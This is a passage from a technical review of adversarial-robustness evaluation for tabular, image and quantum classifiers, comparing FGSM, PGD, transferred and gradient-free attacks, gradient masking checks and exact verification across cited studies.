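If the surrogate is a logistic regression with a positive weight on income, FGSM raises this customer's income and changes the tree's prediction at any ε above 0.01. If the weight is negative, FGSM lowers income and the prediction stays the same at every ε. Even an accurate surrogate can have a negative weight, as in the duplicated-column example, where an accurate logistic regression gave two identical columns weights of 3.2 and −2.0. With that surrogate, FGSM would change the prediction of a tree that splits on the first copy at an ε just above 0.01,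 but no ε would change the prediction of a tree that splits on the second, although the two trees make the same prediction on every real record.

For a linear target, the surrogate's effect has a simple formula. Let q be the share of the target's total absolute weight that lies on features the surrogate moves the wrong way. The transferred step then changes the score by ε‖w‖₁(1 − 2q) instead of ε‖w‖₁, so

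budget at which transfer succeeds = minimum adversarial budget / (1 − 2q)

If q is one half or more, the transfer never succeeds. For the savings customer with weights (1.2, −0.8, 0.5) and a score of 1.24, this gives:

| Feature the surrogate moves the wrong way | q | Budget at which transfer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.496 |
| Interest rate | 0.20 | 0.827 |
| Age | 0.32 | 1.38 |
| Income | 0.48 | 12.4 |
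| Income and interest rate | 0.68 | never |

The target is the same in every row, and so is its sensitivity.

A very crude surrogate can supply the direction of a perturbation. Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, ranked the features of phishing websites by importance and moved the top few towards the average legitimate website. FGSM would move these features in the same directions if it were applied to a linear model whose weights had the same signs as the differences between the class averages. On their main dataset, the attack did best against logistic regression at a budget of 0.246 and against tree models at 4.0, the largest they tried. Their budget is a fraction of the sum of a record's scaled features, so it isn't comparable with ε. The larger budget for trees could mean that trees are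 less sensitive, or that class averages are a poor guide to where trees put their thresholds. On another phishing dataset, the best budget was 0.491 for both logistic regression and boosted trees.

### Estimating the slope

An evaluator can also estimate each feature's slope from the target model itself, by changing the feature slightly and measuring the change in the loss:

slope ≈ (J(x + h) − J(x)) / h

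A smaller h usually gives a better estimate for smooth functions, until rounding errors dominate, but for trees a small h usually gives zero. With h = 0.001, the savings tree gives the same output at 0.290 and 0.291, so the estimate is zero. With h = 0.02, the second value is 0.31, which is past the threshold, and the estimate has the right sign. With h = −0.02, the estimate is zero again because the threshold is in the other direction. To find thresholds within a given budget, an evaluator has to try changes of up to that size in both directions.

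Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show how misleading this can be. They extended their work on neural networks for phishing and intrusion detection to random forests and XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, using standardised features and perturbation budgets up to 0.3. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy was 0.981 without an attack. Averaged over the budgets, it was 0.980 under ZOO, which estimates gradients by finite differences, and 0.362 under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Giving ZOO 200 steps instead of 20 made no difference.

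The choice of attack also reversed the ranking of the two ensembles. XGBoost looked more robust than the random forest under ZOO (0.980 against 0.915) and far less robust under Square Attack (0.362 against 0.793). These figures come from 300 test records and one random seed, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Smoothing the splits

Another option is to replace each hard split with a gradual one. For the savings tree, the jump at 0.30 becomes

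σ((x − 0.30) / τ)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and τ sets the width of the transition. At x = 0.29 and τ = 0.1, the slope is about 2.5, so FGSM raises income and the original tree changes its answer.

If τ is very small, the smooth tree is close to the original, but its slope rounds to zero a short distance from the threshold. A large τ keeps the slope nonzero further from the threshold, but neighbouring thresholds blur together and the slope's sign may be wrong for the original tree. The smooth tree is a surrogate built from the target, so the evaluator still has to test the altered records on the original tree.

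### Solving for the nearest change

For a single tree, the minimum adversarial budget can be calculated exactly. Each leaf covers a box in the input space, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. To reach a leaf, every feature outside its limits must move to the nearer limit, and the budget needed is the largest of these moves. The minimum is the smallest budget needed to reach any leaf with a different label.

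An ensemble is harder because the attacker needs a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that a single record can reach. With 100 trees of 50 leaves each, there are 50¹⁰⁰ combinations, most of which no record can reach. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0/1 variable for each threshold shows which side the altered record falls on. The constraints keep these variables consistent (a value above 0.30 is also above 0.20), select one leaf per tree and require the sum of the leaf values to give a different label. The solver minimises the altered record's distance from the original.

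Kantchelian and colleagues found that both random forests and boosted trees were extremely easy to fool on handwritten digits, so a zero gradient did not protect these models. The paper also offers a faster method, which computes finite differences efficiently for the whole ensemble but is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that fools the model.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, applied the exact method to detectors of network attacks. For a fixed budget, the program searches for any allowed perturbation that hides an attack, and certifies the record if none exists. Zaro also ran a search that needs less computation, which tries values just above and just below each threshold within the budget. It can find perturbations that a full step of ε misses. If a tree's output changes only between 0.30 and 0.35, a step of 0.1 from 0.29 lands at 0.39,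 where the output is the same as at 0.29.

Zaro's random forest still detected 100.0% of attacks under FGSM perturbations transferred from a neural network, even at a budget of 0.5 standard deviations. This result alone would be weak evidence of robustness, but the exact search certified at least 98.8% of a sample of attack records at the same budget. The forest was therefore robust to the allowed changes, which covered 42 of the 82 features. Zaro suspects that many of the forest's splits use the other 40 features, but did not test this.

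Nearest-neighbour classifiers also have an exact solution. A record x is closer to training point a than to training point b when

2(b − a)·x < ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

which is linear in x. The region where a given training point is the nearest is therefore bounded by flat surfaces, and a linear program finds the smallest ε that reaches it. Repeating this for every training point with a different label gives the minimum budget for a classifier that uses one neighbour. An evaluator can also make the vote smooth by weighting every training point by a Gaussian function of its distance, which turns the classifier into a kernel machine with an ordinary gradient.

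### Two forests under attack

Two studies of transferred FGSM seem to disagree about random forests. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, classified faults in motor bearings from vibration measurements. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, classified traffic from internet-connected devices.

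| | Bearings | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the forest's perturbations | A separate neural network | The "CNN" in the comparison |
| Source of the networks' perturbations | The same separate network | Each network's own gradients |
| Features | 12 vibration statistics | 30, including flow ID, ports and timestamp |
| Scaling | Not stated, probably standardised | Standardised on training data |
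| Largest classes | Ball faults and inner-race faults, 38% each | Port scans 36%, benign traffic 27% |
| Forest before the attack | F1 score of 1 | 99.98% accuracy |
| Forest after the attack | F1 score of 0.83 at ε = 0.05 | 26.8% accuracy at ε = 0.01 |

(The F1 score combines the share of a class's records that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. The bearing features were probably standardised because one example record has a root mean square of −0.65, impossible in raw units, and a skewness of 1.46, which rules out scaling to between −1 and 1.)

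On the bearings, a kernel support vector machine's score fell by only 0.01 at ε = 0.05, and the nearest-neighbour score stayed at 0.99. A small neural network's score fell from 1 to 0.95, and the score of quadratic discriminant analysis, which has curved decision boundaries, fell from 0.96 to 0.52. Similarity to the surrogate doesn't explain this order by itself, because the small network was the most similar in design but lost less than the forest.

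At ε = 0.03, the forest misclassified 498 of 658 healthy bearings as ball faults, and these false alarms made up 71% of its errors. Its error rate on faulty bearings was 5.6%, slightly lower than the 6.5% of a single decision tree, but the tree classified every healthy bearing correctly. Healthy records may lie so close together that one badly placed group of thresholds affects nearly all of them. The forest's score is therefore weak evidence about forests in general.

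The collapse on network traffic has a different pattern. A model that labelled every record benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and an F1 score, weighted by class size, of 0.114. The forest scored 26.8% and 0.116 at ε = 0.01, and almost the same at 0.05. It was probably labelling nearly every record benign, which a confusion matrix would confirm or rule out. Raj and colleagues write that benign classification failed, but the two accounts may be compatible, because labelling every attack benign would reduce the benign class's own F1 score to 0.42.

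Here too, the forest's similarity to the surrogate is unlikely to explain its loss of accuracy. At ε = 0.01, FGSM left the CNN (a fully connected network, despite its name) with an accuracy of 95.5%, so perturbations designed for the CNN barely affected it but sharply reduced the forest's accuracy. It seems more likely that almost any shift of that size would have done the same damage.

This could happen in at least two ways. If packet counts have a standard deviation of 1,000 because of a few huge transfers, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of 10 packets, which could cover the whole difference between a scan and an ordinary connection. If timestamps have a standard deviation of one day, the same budget allows a shift of about 14 minutes, which might move a record out of the period when the experimenters ran a particular attack. Raj and colleagues separately tested random noise, which could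 check both ideas, but they give no noise results for the forest.

They attribute the collapse to the forest's hard thresholds, which they say let tiny changes flip a prediction. The savings tree shows that thresholds can have this effect, but Zaro's forest also had hard thresholds and withstood budgets 50 times as large. Zaro removed identifiers, ports and timestamps and took logarithms before standardising, so a budget allowed a percentage change instead of a fixed number of packets. The attack could also change only about half of the features. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and nobody has tested them separately.

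### Transferred and white-box results do not belong in one ranking

A transferred result mixes the target's sensitivity with its similarity to the surrogate. Zaro's neural networks show how large the second part can be, because they faced both kinds of attack at the same budget. The table gives the share of attacks detected at ε = 0.5:

| | Random signs | Transferred PGD | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
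| 1D-CNN | 96.7% | 75.8% | 22.0% |
| FT-Transformer | 98.8% | 97.4% | 82.4% |

Using the model's own gradients lowered detection by 54 points more than the transferred attack did for the convolutional network, and by 15 points more for the transformer. Because this gap differs between models, no single correction would convert transferred results into white-box ones. Against the transformer, the transferred attack was barely more effective than random signs.

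For this reason, a forest's accuracy under transferred perturbations can't be ranked against a network's white-box accuracy, but it does set an upper limit on the forest's own worst-case accuracy. For the traffic forest at ε = 0.01, that limit is 26.8%. The forest was probably more sensitive than the CNN at that budget, since it did far worse under a weaker attack, but the 69-point gap doesn't measure how much more sensitive it was. If the transfer had failed, as it did on Zaro's forest, the result would have set no useful limit.

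Some papers don't say which kind of result they report. In *Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security*, Heydari and Nyarko ran PGD against a random forest and a neural network but didn't state which model's gradients they used to attack the forest. With a budget of 1% of each feature's range, accuracy fell from 87% to 70% for the forest and from 79% to 50% for the network, the opposite ranking to the one Raj and colleagues found. If both models were attacked with perturbations computed on the network, the attack was white-box for the network and transferred for the forest, which would favour the forest. Without knowing the source of the gradients, we can't treat the ranking as evidence about either model family.

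### Is transfer the realistic test?

Raj and colleagues argue that transfer is the realistic case. An attacker usually can't inspect a company's forest but can train a substitute on similar data, and perturbations often carry over between models. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi assumes such an attacker, who knows the features and has similar training data but doesn't know which algorithm the target uses.

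I think this is a good reason to report transferred results, but it applies to networks as much as to forests. An attacker who can't see the forest's splits can't see the network's weights either, yet Raj and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the networks. The bearing study is more consistent because every model received perturbations from the same outside network. Its scores can be used to rank the models, but only by how well they withstand an attacker who uses that network as a substitute. A different substitute could change the order, so a security test should use several, including at least one tree-based model attacked through its thresholds.

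Some systems return a score for any record submitted, so an attacker without access to the parameters can search using those scores alone instead of relying on transfer. Zaro ran such a search, changing one feature at a time and keeping each change that lowered the score. At ε = 0.5, the search cut the convolutional network's detection rate to 18.7% on a smaller sample, slightly below the 22.0% under white-box PGD and far below the 75.8% under transfer.

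## Whether the rankings survive stronger attacks

FGSM measures the sensitivity of two-class linear models exactly, but on nonlinear models it can miss harmful perturbations that a better search would find. Any FGSM ranking that compares the two is therefore biased in favour of the nonlinear models.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single step with a series of shorter ones:

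1. Choose a random point in the box around the record.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point and move every feature by a step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, return it to the edge of the box.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until T steps are complete.
5. Start again from other random points, R times in all, and keep the result with the highest loss.

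In symbols, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

where Π is the projection back into the box in step 3. Scholten set α = 2ε/T, which is just enough for a feature to cross the whole box in T steps.

Suppose two features change by a and b, and the true class's score minus its rival's is then 0.6 − 0.5a − 0.1b + 2ab. The model is right as long as this margin is positive. At the original record, both slopes are negative, so FGSM raises both features. With ε = 0.5 it lands on (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.8, and the model is more certain of the right answer than before. PGD with five steps of 0.2, starting from the record itself, does better:

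| Step | a | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.10 |

After the first step, the slope for b has changed sign, so PGD starts lowering b. In steps 3 and 5, the projection stops a feature at the edge of the box.

PGD can also get stuck. From a starting point of (−0.3, 0.4) it moves to (−0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.30 and any small allowed change raises it. More steps would not help, but a restart elsewhere in the box might. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues write in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that the random start is the only difference between PGD and an earlier attack that repeats the FGSM step.

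PGD with five steps from five starting points requires 25 gradients for each record. Scholten measured a running time about 16.5 times that of FGSM. PGD also isn't always the strongest attack. Sheatsley and colleagues recombined the parts of well-known attacks into 576 variants and found that their relative performance depended heavily on the data, the model's training and the limits on the attacker.

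### When the gradient is no guide

PGD chooses every step from the gradient, so it can fail wherever the gradient is uninformative. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as when a network's gradients do not help to find adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) identifies several causes: operations without a usable derivative, numerical errors, randomness at test time, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Seven of the nine defences it examined from one machine learning conference appeared robust because of such effects.

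Saturation is the simplest cause to reproduce. Multiplying the weights (1.2, −0.8, 0.5) and constant of the savings classifier by 14 raises the customer's score from 1.24 to 17.4 and lowers the probability of the wrong class to about 3 in 100 million. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the true class then rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is proportional to one minus that probability, so code that does this subtraction gets zero, and FGSM leaves the customer's record unchanged even though the minimum adversarial budget is still 0.496.

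PGD started from the original record would not move either, though a random start might land at a lower score, where the gradient is no longer zero. A simpler remedy is to differentiate the score instead of the loss. AutoAttack is a standard suite of three white-box attacks and one that needs no gradients. One of its losses, for problems with three or more classes, divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying every score by 14 does not change it.

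A jagged loss surface causes a different failure. Suppose the margin is 0.3 − a + 0.01 sin(1000a). The ripple never changes the margin by more than 0.01, so raising a by 0.32 always changes the label. But the ripple's slope reaches 10, while the underlying slope is −1. The computed slope therefore has the wrong sign at about 47% of points, and PGD steps in the right direction only slightly more than half the time. Estimating the slope from the margins 0.1 on either side of a point gives a value between −1.1 and −0.9, so its sign is always right.

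### Checks that expose masking

Several checks can reveal whether an attack falls short of the worst case. More steps and restarts should not make an attack less successful, and PGD should beat FGSM. At a large enough budget, adversarial accuracy should fall to zero for any classifier that predicts more than one label, because the box around each input eventually contains a point that the classifier labels differently. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that attacks with access to gradients should outperform attacks without it. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) adds that a white-box attack is weak if perturbations computed on another model work better.

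A common gradient-free attack is SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It draws a random pattern Δ of +1s and −1s, one for each feature, and estimates the gradient as

Δ · (J(x + hΔ) − J(x − hΔ)) / 2h

then averages over several patterns. Each pattern takes two evaluations of the model, however many features there are. The estimate is noisy because every feature's slope contaminates every other's. On an image with 784 equally important pixels, an average over 16 patterns gets the sign of a given pixel's slope right only about 56% of the time. SPSA can therefore reveal severe masking when it beats PGD, but when it loses, milder masking may still be present.

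Passing all the usual checks for gradient obfuscation doesn't prove that it is absent. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample to a popular list of five warning signs. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) identifies another, subtler cause of overstated robustness.

Exact verification, which Zaro used on a random forest, avoids the problem. It also works for small piecewise-linear networks, but Scholten thought it required too much computation for large transformers.

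### TabPFN on synthetic tables

Scholten's bachelor's thesis (Leiden University, July 2026) shows how misleading a gradient attack can be. TabPFN, the pretrained network in the comparison, is a transformer that takes the labelled training rows and a new record as input and predicts the record's label in one pass, without fitting its weights to the table. Its output has a gradient with respect to the record, so FGSM and PGD can both attack it directly.

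The first experiment used five synthetic tables with five standardised features each. Up to ε = 0.5, the success rates were low and similar for TabPFN, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. At larger budgets, FGSM succeeded much less often against TabPFN than against the linear models. Under PGD, with five steps and five restarts, all three models had similar success rates. PGD cannot improve on FGSM for the two linear models, so the change must have come from TabPFN. On one table, PGD's success rate fell as the budget grew, which means it was still missing some perturbations.

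The ranking of TabPFN against small neural networks reversed under the stronger attack. Averaged over the budgets, FGSM fooled TabPFN less often than the networks, but PGD with ten steps fooled it more often. The difference under PGD was clear up to a budget of about 0.7, above which the error bars overlapped. Each table had only 25 test records, so one record moves the success rate by about four percentage points. Adversarial training barely helped one of the networks, perhaps because the training used a budget of 0.1 and the tests went up to 1.

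Scholten also varied the number of features, and PGD fooled TabPFN at smaller budgets with 15 or 25 features than with 5. FGSM needed much larger budgets throughout and showed no consistent trend, so FGSM alone would not have revealed the effect of dimension on this model.

### TabPFN on real records

TabPFN kept its advantage on the Wisconsin breast cancer data after the switch to PGD. The dataset has 30 standardised features and 569 tumour records, 142 of which were in the test set. With 20 steps and 10 restarts at ε = 0.5, PGD succeeded on 24 records for TabPFN, compared with 94 for logistic regression and 101 for the support vector machine.

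Scholten then gave the linear models' adversarial examples to TabPFN. Of the 94 that fooled logistic regression, 96.8% also fooled TabPFN. Of the 101 that fooled the support vector machine, 96 also fooled TabPFN. PGD on TabPFN had failed to find these harmful perturbations.

These counts give a lower bound on TabPFN's true vulnerability. Its reported accuracy implies three mistakes before any attack, so the 96 transferred successes include at least 93 records that it had classified correctly. That is 67% of its 139 correct answers, compared with 17% under direct PGD. The same calculation at each budget gives:

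| ε | TabPFN, direct PGD | TabPFN, transfer from the SVM | Logistic regression, PGD | Linear SVM, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9% | at least 30% | 28% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 17% | at least 67% | 69% | 74% |
| 0.75 | 30% | at least 84% | 89% | 94% |
| 1 | 40% | at least 91% | 97% | 99% |

TabPFN's large advantage over logistic regression almost disappears under stronger attacks. It is still unclear whether TabPFN is slightly more or less sensitive than logistic regression, because the linear models' sensitivity figures are essentially exact, while TabPFN's are only lower bounds.

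Scholten suggests that TabPFN may be the less robust model, since adversarial examples transfer to it more readily than from it. At ε = 0.5, only 70.8% of the examples that fooled TabPFN also fooled logistic regression. But this asymmetry is weak evidence about the ranking, because the 69% attack success rate against logistic regression is already the worst case, whether or not TabPFN's adversarial examples fool it.

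The TabPFN results also show why evaluators need more than one check. None of the PGD settings matched the transferred attacks, and FGSM's curve levelled off well below PGD's in a search up to 4 standard deviations. Other checks looked normal, since PGD beat FGSM and became more successful when the number of restarts was doubled from 5 to 10.

### Four more tables

To save computing time, Scholten used FGSM instead of PGD for four further datasets. They cover survival after surgery (Haberman), spam emails (Spambase), sonar echoes from mines and rocks (Connectionist Bench) and radar signals (Ionosphere). The results at ε = 0.5 were:

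| Table | Test records | FGSM successes on TabPFN | FGSM successes on logistic regression | Of these, also fool TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 77 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Spambase | 1,151 | 479 | 971 | 955 |
| Connectionist Bench | 52 | 4 | 43 | 38 |
| Ionosphere | 88 | 50 | 76 | 61 |

The Wisconsin pattern also appears on Spambase, which has a much larger test set. Adversarial examples made against logistic regression fooled TabPFN about twice as often as FGSM examples made against TabPFN itself.

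On Connectionist Bench, the difference is even larger, with 38 successes against 4. At ε = 0.25, only half of logistic regression's adversarial examples fooled TabPFN, but that was 19 records, compared with 1 under direct FGSM. Scholten warns that the small counts make this table hard to interpret. The warning applies mainly to transfer from TabPFN to the linear models, which rests on four examples at ε = 0.5.

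The results on Ionosphere are less clear. Transfer from logistic regression worked only slightly better than direct FGSM, and transfer rates were similar in both directions. At ε = 0.25, the attack caused 66 errors in logistic regression, and only 30 of those adversarial examples also caused errors in TabPFN. TabPFN may be more robust at that budget, or both attacks may have missed perturbations that would have worked. TabPFN was also over ten percentage points more accurate than the linear models, which Scholten mentions as a possible factor.

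The Haberman dataset is too small to support conclusions about transfer, but it does support a ranking. At ε = 1, FGSM succeeded against 36 of TabPFN's predictions, 7 of logistic regression's and 6 of the support vector machine's. A stronger attack could only increase TabPFN's count, so TabPFN is the most sensitive model on these test records. However, the linear models' robustness may mean little, because with accuracies of around 70% they could be giving nearly every patient the same prediction.

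(Some counts don't fit the reported accuracies. On Ionosphere at ε = 1, the attack broke 79 of logistic regression's answers, although an accuracy of 86.4% leaves only 76 correct ones. The accuracies may come from a different run, so differences of a few records mean little.)

### Kernel machines under PGD

Yadav and colleagues used stronger attacks from the start when they compared kernel machines with neural networks on five image datasets and three tabular ones. They chose each model's settings by its clean accuracy. On the images, they ran 100-step PGD and AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adapts its step size, and reported the lower of the two accuracies.

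This test is much stricter than FGSM, but it could be somewhat stronger. It uses only one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Taking the lower of the two attacks' accuracies also misses records that only the other attack can break. If each attack breaks a different 30 of 100 records, the lower accuracy is 70%, even though the two attacks together break 60 records.

The table gives adversarial accuracy for a support vector machine and two convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the much larger WideResNet. The support vector machine uses a Laplacian kernel, which decays with the distance between two inputs rather than the squared distance. Perturbation budgets are in pixel units, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

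| Budget | Clothing: SVM | LeNet | WideResNet | Japanese characters: SVM | LeNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.5% | 93.6% | 90.5% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 2/255 | 86.6% | 74.8% | 55.6% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| 8/255 | 69.1% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 82.9% | 87.3% | 95.0% |
| 20/255 | 34.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 60.4% | 57.6% | 30.7% |

On clothing images, the support vector machine kept far more of its accuracy than either network. On Japanese characters, WideResNet did best for perturbations up to 8/255 and worst at 20/255. Its higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain its lead at 8/255, because the attack also turned a smaller share of its correct answers into errors (4%, against 8% for the support vector machine).

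Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are consistently more robust than normally trained networks. Their evidence supports this for most of their image comparisons, especially at large perturbation budgets, but not for every network and budget. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, LeNet was more robust than the kernel machines under the maximum norm. An earlier study by Wang found that kernel support vector machines were not robust, and Yadav and colleagues contrast that result with those from their own carefully tuned models.

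### Did the kernel machines mask their gradients?

Yadav and colleagues used SPSA to check for masking and found a severe case in a random feature classifier, which approximates a kernel machine with a large number of random waves. For Laplacian kernels, the frequencies come from a heavy-tailed distribution, so some of the waves are extremely short, like the ripple in the earlier example. On Japanese characters at 8/255, the classifier was 84.6% accurate under PGD but only 30.1% accurate under SPSA. PGD alone would have made it look almost as robust as LeNet.

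For the ordinary kernel machines, SPSA was weaker than PGD, which Yadav and colleagues take as confirmation that there was no masking. But SPSA was so much weaker that it could have missed substantial masking. On Japanese characters at 20/255, the Laplacian support vector machine's accuracy was 83.7% under SPSA and 60.4% under PGD. SPSA used only 16 patterns per gradient estimate for most models and 32 for kernel logistic regression, on images with 784 pixels.

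The most striking result also lacks a published SPSA comparison. On Japanese characters at 40/255, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept an accuracy of 73.4%, against 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet. The table that compares SPSA with PGD for this model covers clothing and digits but not characters. (The figures for the Gaussian support vector machine under the same conditions disagree, at 16.2% in the text and 3.9% in a table.)

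Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, but think this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. They did not test transferred perturbations, which revealed TabPFN's weakness. A hidden weakness would have to be large to reverse the ranking on clothing images, where the support vector machine leads LeNet by 42 points at 8/255. But TabPFN's gap between direct and transferred attacks was about 50 points at ε = 0.5, so a transfer test would be worth running.

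### Kernel machines on tables

The results on tables are less favourable to kernel machines. Here Yadav and colleagues used an attack that also tries to keep records valid, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.075. These are not pixel units, and the description of the experiment doesn't say how the columns were scaled. The models were a neural network, kernel ridge regression and a recursive feature machine, which is a kernel machine that learns how much weight to give each feature. Accuracy at a budget of 0.03 was:

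| | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 38.1% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| Bank Marketing | 80.8% | 85.6% | 66.2% |
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |

Yadav and colleagues name Adult as the only table on which kernel machines were less robust than the network. This is true only if the network is compared with the better kernel machine on each table. Kernel ridge regression did slightly worse than the network on Phishing, and the recursive feature machine did much worse on Bank Marketing.

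These accuracies also cover only the records that stayed valid under the attack, and those records can differ between models. On Bank Marketing at 0.075, kernel ridge regression's accuracy rose from 89.7% before the attack to 91.9% after the attack's first stage. A change in which records were counted could explain the increase.

### What random noise adds

Nassiri and colleagues used random noise of the same maximum size as a control, which tests whether the direction of the step matters. If FGSM does no better than noise on a table with many columns, then probably either the model is fragile in every direction or the gradient carries no useful information.

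In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) used this control on two small quantum classifiers that detect network attacks. They compressed 78 traffic features into 4 and rescaled each of the 4 to an angle between 0 and π, which rotates one quantum bit. The perturbation budgets are therefore in radians rather than standard deviations. The circuit's output lies between −1 and 1, and its sign gives the label.

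The two classifiers had the same circuit but different training methods. For attack traffic that it classified correctly, the wide-margin model had a median output of 0.54, ignoring the sign. The narrow-margin model had a median of only 0.07, so its decisions were much closer to the boundary. The success rates were:

| ε | Narrow margin: FGSM | Noise | Ratio | Wide margin: FGSM | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
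| 0.05 | 48.9% | 2.0% | 24.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.10 | 53.3% | 11.6% | 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 60.0% | 17.3% | 3.5 | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 91.1% | 26.7% | 3.4 | 71.7% | 3.5% |

On the narrow-margin model, FGSM succeeded 24 times as often as noise at ε = 0.05 and about three times as often at 0.50. Ajmal and colleagues infer that keeping the gradients secret becomes less valuable as ε grows. But the difference in success rates rises from 47 to 64 percentage points, which suggests otherwise. The ratio has to fall once noise begins to succeed, because FGSM's success rate can't exceed 100%.

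A linear model shows the same fall. Suppose it has four features with equal weights, and a record's minimum adversarial budget is r. FGSM succeeds at every budget above r, while uniform random noise succeeds in 4% of draws at 2r, 20% at 4r and 37% at 10r. The ratio of FGSM's success rate to that of random noise therefore falls from 24 to 5 to 2.7. The ratio depends on how far the budget exceeds the minimum, even though the model and the quality of the attack stay the same.

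The ratio of 24 is also imprecise. Before perturbation, the narrow-margin model classified 45 of 60 attack records correctly. FGSM caused it to misclassify 22 of these, while noise caused an average of 0.9 misclassifications over ten draws. Different results in a few of those draws would have changed the ratio considerably.

Part of the gap between FGSM and uniform noise also comes from the size of the changes. FGSM moves every feature by the full ε unless the feature reaches the end of its range, whereas uniform noise moves it by half as much on average. Moving each feature up or down by ε at random, as Zaro did, would isolate the effect of direction.

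The wide-margin model looks much less sensitive than the narrow-margin one, and Ajmal and colleagues recommend reporting the margin alongside accuracy. They caution that the training method differed too, and a follow-up experiment didn't separate its effect from that of the margin. The models' accuracies also differed, at 92.2% and 86.8%.

Ajmal and colleagues left PGD for future work, so the wide-margin model's zeros at 0.05 and 0.10 don't prove that it is robust at those budgets. With only four inputs, a direct search would be feasible. Trying 21 values of each angle would take 194,481 evaluations per record and would be a stronger check than random noise.

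### When one step is enough

For a two-class linear model, FGSM is sufficient as long as the code differentiates the score or the computed gradient hasn't rounded to zero. FGSM can also show that a curved model is more sensitive than a linear one, as in the Haberman result at ε = 1, because its successes are real and a better attack would only add to them. It can't show that the curved model is less sensitive, and on Wisconsin even the PGD results were misleading.

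Two curved models are harder to rank, since the attack may miss more adversarial perturbations on one than on the other. An evaluator should run PGD with enough steps and restarts for the success rate to stop rising, add a gradient-free attack and perturbations transferred from a logistic regression, and count a record as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it. The transferred perturbations take almost no compute, and on Wisconsin and Spambase they revealed far more of TabPFN's weaknesses than perturbations from its own gradients did.

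## Experiments that change or restrict the input space

PGD, transferred perturbations and random noise all draw from the same box of allowed perturbations as FGSM. Other experiments change the box by altering the data while keeping its meaning, applying the budget before a feature map instead of after it, or converting features into the settings of a quantum circuit. An evaluator can also shrink the box by excluding records that could never occur.

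### The same pictures with different pixel values

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui et al., 2019) starts with two artificial problems in which each input is a list of d numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one problem, the label depends on whether the first number exceeds one half, and in the other, on whether the average of all the numbers does. A perfect classifier exists for both, and an invertible map can turn one problem into the other, so clean accuracy can't distinguish them.

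The two problems differ greatly in robustness. In the first, a perturbation of up to ε can change the answer only for inputs whose first number lies within ε of one half, which is a fraction 2ε of all inputs. In the second, the average of many numbers is usually close to one half, and the attack can shift it by the full ε. Ding and colleagues prove that the attack then succeeds on at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) of inputs, where d is the count of numbers in each input. With d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the fraction is 20% in the first problem and at least 96.8% in the second.

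They then changed real pictures. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they pushed every pixel value x towards black or white:

new x = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the picture stays the same, and as p grows each colour channel approaches pure black and white. For handwritten digits the change was the opposite, a blurring of the sharp edges. New networks were trained and tested on each version, so none was tested on a kind of picture it hadn't been trained on. The attack was PGD, and the networks it was used against had been adversarially trained.

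| Pictures | Budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 8/255 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 8/255 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 8/255 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
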